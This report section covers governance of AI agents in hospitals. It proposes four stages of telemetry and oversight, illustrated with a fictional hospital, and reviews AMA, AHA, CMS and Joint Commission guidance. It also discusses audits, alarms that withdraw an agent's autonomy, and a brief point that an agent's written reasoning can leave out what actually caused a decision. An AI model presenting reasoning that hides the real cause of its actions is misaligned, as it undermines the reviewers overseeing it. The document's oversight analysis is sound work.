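Unread logs were a problem in health care before AI agents. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a federal privacy case. According to the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated practice to open patients' records daily for a year, and nobody had noticed. In several risk analyses between 2007 and 2012, the group had itself found that it wasn't regularly reviewing its access records.

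Telling people to read everything can have the same result. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) proposed regular meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved an AI recommendation since the previous meeting. At the fictional hospital, spending two minutes on each of the month's 1,000 requests would take 33 hours of meetings. The participants would probably start to skim, as reviewers do in approval queues, and they would learn more from a random sample.

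Utah came close to the opposite mistake when officials approved a plan for prescription renewals without physician review before they had data on renewals. They relied partly on a study of urgent-care visits. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the state had not yet acted on the plan.

A committee can also have real power without using data about the task. *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel at its July 2026 summit, reports that CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, dropped an AI scribe vendor that couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data. CommonSpirit's 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, but the account doesn't mention error rates or how many proposals the committee approved.

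CommonSpirit's dashboard tracks 260 active AI tools. Beside its AI figures, it shows that 120 people died in parking areas at North American hospitals in the previous year, as a reminder that health care has many other risks. That is a fair point, but to decide about an agent, a committee needs to know which tools act without review and how often they are wrong.

### Four stages for each task

The table below shows one way to develop telemetry and governance at the same pace. It is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it in a hospital.

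| | Stage 1: inventory and access logs | Stage 2: decision records | Stage 3: adjudicated task data | Stage 4: continuing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | List of all agents; a separate account for each in the audit log | A decision record for every case, which staff compare with the receiving systems' lists | Verdicts on a random sample, including approved cases | Continuing random audit with an alarm chart |
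| Governance duty | A named owner can stop the agent | A body outside the owner's office can refuse or end its use | The body writes down error limits before it sees the results | Software withdraws autonomy after an alarm; the body decides whether to restore it |
| Highest autonomy | Shadow mode | Approval mode | Approval mode, or a short trial in which staff judge every case afterwards | Bounded autonomy |
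| Test for moving on | Every agent account has an owner, who can stop the agent in a drill | Staff can explain ten random cases from the records alone and account for a month's submissions | Upper bounds on the error rates are below the limits; a test alarm returns the agent to approval mode | None; a new model sends the task back to an earlier stage |
| Staff | Part-time owner and IT administrator | The same, plus an analyst and reviewers for every case | The same, plus two qualified adjudicators | Analyst, adjudicators for the audit, and enough reviewers to take the work back |

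The stages apply to individual tasks, so a hospital could be at stage 4 for checking the status of requests and at stage 2 for submitting them. To reach a stage, a task has to meet both the telemetry and the governance requirements for that stage. If the fictional hospital had complete decision records but nobody outside the authorization office could refuse to let the agent be used, the task would still be at stage 1.

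Patient 4417's request shows why telemetry and governance are both necessary. A reviewer couldn't explain the refusal from the stage 1 audit log, but can find the outdated criteria within minutes using the stage 2 record. But if only a monthly committee could stop the agent, and a tenth of the agent's submissions fell under those criteria, the agent could send up to 80 more of these submissions before the next meeting. The owner should therefore be able to stop the agent at once, and the committee should decide when it may resume.

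The amount of staff work doesn't fall steadily from one stage to the next. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to prepare or judge a request and five minutes to approve one. For 800 submissions a month, the totals are:

| Stage | Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff prepare every request by hand | 267 |
| 2 | Staff approve every request | 67 |
| 3 | Staff approve every request, and two people judge 200 of them | 200 |
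| 4 | Staff approve 100 high-risk requests, and one person judges 200 others | 75 |

These figures exclude escalated requests, meetings and the analyst's work. Stage 3 takes three times as many hours as stage 2, so managers will be tempted to skip it. At this volume, stage 4 saves no staff time compared with stage 2.

The savings appear at larger volumes, because the audit doesn't have to grow with the number of submissions. With 8,000 submissions a month, including 1,000 high-risk ones, approving everything would take 667 hours. At stage 4, the same audit and the high-risk approvals would take 150 hours.

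### Published guidance for each stage

Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that industry groups have written guidance on agents in the absence of federal regulation. Most of this guidance supports the order of the stages but leaves out the tests for moving from one stage to the next.

For stage 1, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells organizations to ask who will be accountable for oversight and whether they need new committees or can use existing ones. The first of the eight steps in its 2025 toolkit is executive accountability, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

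A list of purchased products is no longer a complete inventory. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, recounts an Oracle manager's description of how AI could help someone build an application in a day. If an employee builds one to sort referrals, colleagues may depend on it before IT knows it exists. The hospital can find some of these applications by searching the audit log for accounts that work faster than any person could. Applications that run under an employee's login, or only receive text that someone pastes in, are harder to find.

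The inventory should also list what each agent is allowed to do. Josephson distinguishes between reading a referral, suggesting a destination, placing the referral in a queue and updating a record. An entry such as "automates referral intake" would not show whether an agent only reads referrals or also changes the chart.

For stage 2, the main lesson from the American Hospital Association's panel is that governance needs the power to refuse. A policy requiring human review isn't enough, because *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* observes that "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in health care. Josephson suggests more useful questions, such as whether reviewers can see the source information and the agent's uncertainty, and whether they can correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow. The review fields in a decision record can show the answers for each case.

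The committee also needs people who know the task. HealthLeaders describes a committee at Community Health Network that includes senior medical, financial and information officers and technical staff. Surescripts, which runs the drug database in the Utah pilot, also involves lawyers, product managers, and privacy and security specialists, according to Josephson. For prior authorization, the committee should include someone from the authorization office, who would know how often insurers change their criteria.

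The AMA's framework of October 2026 is closest to stage 3. Kallur explains that providers should evaluate an agent's performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and fit with the patient population, and do so more rigorously when a failure could do more harm. Kallur's summary contains no numerical limits, so a hospital would still have to set its own.

In October 2026, Abu Dhabi's health regulator published a framework for AI systems that could do work now reserved for licensed clinicians. The framework assesses competence for each clinical activity and requires stronger evidence for a wider scope (Global Times, *The Department of Health*, 2026). The regulator will set the thresholds in later standards.

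The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid published a non-binding roadmap for clinical AI in November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) reports that the agency plans to support staged adoption with performance reporting and continuous monitoring. The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) adds that low-risk uses should come first and that the standard for AI is "better than today". This is a sensible comparison, but applying it requires knowing today's error rate, and nobody has published one for ordinary prescription renewals in Utah.

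At stage 4, an agent must maintain its authority through its performance under the AMA's framework, which also asks providers to review the evidence and the permitted actions frequently. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that, under its June 2026 policies, the association will advocate audits of AI-driven clinical review tools every year and after significant changes to models, training data or clinical guidelines. An audit after a change could catch an error like the one in patient 4417's request, provided that someone notices when an insurer's criteria change and the hospital treats that as a reason for an audit. An annual audit alone could leave a fault undetected for almost a year.

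The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance on AI in general in September 2025. It covers governance structures, local risk assessment, training and continuing quality monitoring. It also recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events; the four stages don't include such reporting. If the fictional hospital's vendor had supplied the outdated criteria, other customers could have learned of the problem from such a report. The guidance doesn't set an error rate at which a hospital may stop reviewing every case.

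### Maturity models

A maturity model ranks organizations by how far they have developed a capability. For example, HIMSS has long rated hospitals' electronic records on a scale from 0 to 7. Researchers have proposed a five-level model for AI governance in health care, called HAIRA, with expectations adjusted to an organization's resources.

Managers can use these models to find gaps, but the models grade a whole organization or one of its functions. A hospital with an excellent committee could score well without any data on the task it wants to automate, and a small clinic could score poorly even if it knows exactly how often its one agent is wrong.

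A high HAIRA score also isn't evidence that a hospital uses AI more safely. HAIRA is based on a review of published frameworks, so it reflects what experts recommend. To test whether it predicts safety, researchers would have to compare error rates on similar tasks at hospitals with different scores. They would also have to adjust for each hospital's wealth, since a rich hospital can afford both a better committee and more careful reviewers. The four stages above would need the same test.

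### How ready hospitals are

In a 2026 AMA survey cited by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, roughly double the share in 2023. This figure doesn't show how many of them work with agents or whether anyone checks the results. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2025 that relatively few organizations had a developed AI governance structure or strategy, including for data use and vendor vetting, but it gave no percentage.

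*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of AI agents in health care, conducted in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". Participants saw documentation and administrative work, including prior authorization, as the most workable uses, because mistakes there usually do less harm.

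Participants were less sure how to measure performance. A professor of medicine who is also a chief data scientist said the field doesn't yet know which metrics matter. The head of a health care AI start-up relies on a small group of physicians to try each new release and give feedback. This is a good first check, but it produces opinions, and stage 3 requires an error rate. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite a review, partly by the same researchers, which found that 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and only 5% measured behavior over time.

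They also describe an accountability vacuum. Developers say their product is only a tool, the organizations that deploy it point to the vendor's promises of autonomy, and clinicians remain liable whether or not they follow the advice. The AMA's framework would assign accountability according to who controls a risk, knows about it and can prevent the harm, which requires records. In patient 4417's case, the decision record points to the hospital's own copy of the criteria, not to the vendor.

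Most of the study's participants worked at academic medical centers, technology companies or research institutions, so the findings may not hold at community and rural hospitals. The sample included few administrators, regulators or frontline clinicians with little experience of AI. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe the systems in use.

Practice may also have changed since the interviews. By July 2026, an agent at WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals, was handling more than 140,000 patient calls a month without a clinician present. According to the American Hospital Association, a person reviews every interaction before the agent advances towards greater autonomy. If that means all 140,000 calls, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 4,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly 29 people. WellSpan may be reviewing only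 the first calls of each new kind, which would take much less time but leave later calls without a reviewer's verdict.

### When one committee becomes a choke point

A hospital committee with the power to refuse may cause delays. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warned in an interview with Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a "choke point". For example, if all 25 members of CommonSpirit's committee spent one hour a year on each of its 260 tools, they would need 260 hours of meetings, or 6,500 hours of combined time.

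Emory therefore encourages departments and clinical specialties to set up their own governance. They pass a decision upwards if it meets any of several triggers, including agentic behavior, patient-facing autonomy, a conflict of interest or unauthorized use of AI. Because agentic behavior is a trigger, this model mainly speeds up decisions about simpler tools. Emory's agents, which remind discharged patients to fill their prescriptions, would meet at least two of the triggers.

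The model also depends on departments recognizing a trigger. The participants interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues disagreed about what "agentic" means, and health care staff often used the word for automating a fixed workflow. An authorization office could therefore regard its agent as ordinary automation and never report it. The audit log is a more reliable trigger, because IT staff can search it for any software account that changes a chart or exports documents. They can then ask the account's owner whether a person approves each action.

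*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* makes a related argument for several sets of rules, because academic medical centers use AI in clinical care, research, education and business operations, which have different risks. A single program will either be so strict that researchers and teachers avoid it, or so loose that clinical AI lacks proper oversight. The clinical rules should apply to prior authorization, even though it looks like a business operation, because an error can delay treatment.

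Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, added AI to the duties of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate AI committee. Teams from several departments aim to decide on each proposal within 30 days. That is a reasonable target for deciding whether to start an agent in shadow or approval mode. But the fictional hospital audits 200 cases a month, so it couldn't collect even 300 in that time. If the same deadline applied to granting bounded autonomy, the committee would have to decide without the data.

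Written limits can help a central committee decide faster, because checking an audit should take much less time than debating whether an agent seems trustworthy. The committee could set the record format and the error limits once for each type of task. Departments would then run their own audits and could reduce an agent's autonomy at any time. To increase it, they would send the audit results to the committee, which would check how they drew the sample and calculated the error bounds.

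### Small hospitals that depend on vendors

A small hospital may have no data analyst and little influence over its vendor, but it also may not need bounded autonomy. Suppose it submits 70 authorization requests a month. Preparing them by hand takes about 23 hours, and approving an agent's proposals takes about six. If the agent submitted them alone, auditing only 50 would take 17 hours. Approval mode therefore takes less staff time and is also safer, so the hospital can stay at stage 2 indefinitely unless the approval step delays patients.

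Stage 2 still requires someone who can refuse to give the agent more autonomy. In a hospital with only a few managers, the person who bought the agent may also judge it. Several small hospitals could share a committee, or each could ask a physician from outside the authorization office to decide. A hospital can rely on its vendor for the records, as long as the contract guarantees access to them and the right to switch the agent off.

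Kasey Paulus, WellSpan's chief operating officer, advises community health systems to begin with low-risk uses that bring quick, visible results. WellSpan serves mainly rural and small communities. It develops tools jointly with partners and uses fixed criteria to decide whether to proceed. It started five years ago with one imaging tool and now has 21 AI tools. Its experience shows that gradual growth is feasible, although WellSpan, with nine hospitals, has far more bargaining power than one independent hospital. Low-risk tools also need some checking, and the American Medical Association advises monitoring all AI tools regardless of risk.

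At the same summit, Saad Bashir of Amigo AI, which helps health systems build agents, suggested four questions to ask a vendor before giving an agent more autonomy. The best one is whether the vendor tested the agent on the hospital's own patient population. Another is whether the vendor built the agent specifically for the organization, but that question favors companies like his, and a "yes" doesn't show that the agent works. A third is whether staff can see the agent's reasoning, but seeing it may reassure them too much, since written reasoning can leave out what caused a decision.

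Bashir's last question is whether the agent's improvements come from the hospital's own patients or from a general shared model. Either answer could be a problem, because the hospital's measurements go out of date as the agent changes. A small hospital should instead ask whether the vendor will agree in the contract to give notice of changes and access to old versions.

Small hospitals that want to go beyond stage 2 will usually have to pool their data. A hospital with 70 submissions a month would need more than four months to collect 300 cases, even if it audited every one. Ten such hospitals could collect them in about two weeks if they used the same version of the agent and the same written criteria for errors. The vendor could organize the pool, but someone else should draw the sample and judge the cases, because the vendor benefits from a good result.

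Pooled data can hide a problem that affects only one hospital. If nine hospitals keep their physiotherapy notes in the chart and the tenth stores them as scanned faxes, the agent may work well on average and fail at the tenth. Each hospital should therefore check a few dozen of its own cases before it relies on the shared result. If the agent fails to read half of one hospital's notes, checking even ten cases will almost certainly reveal the problem.
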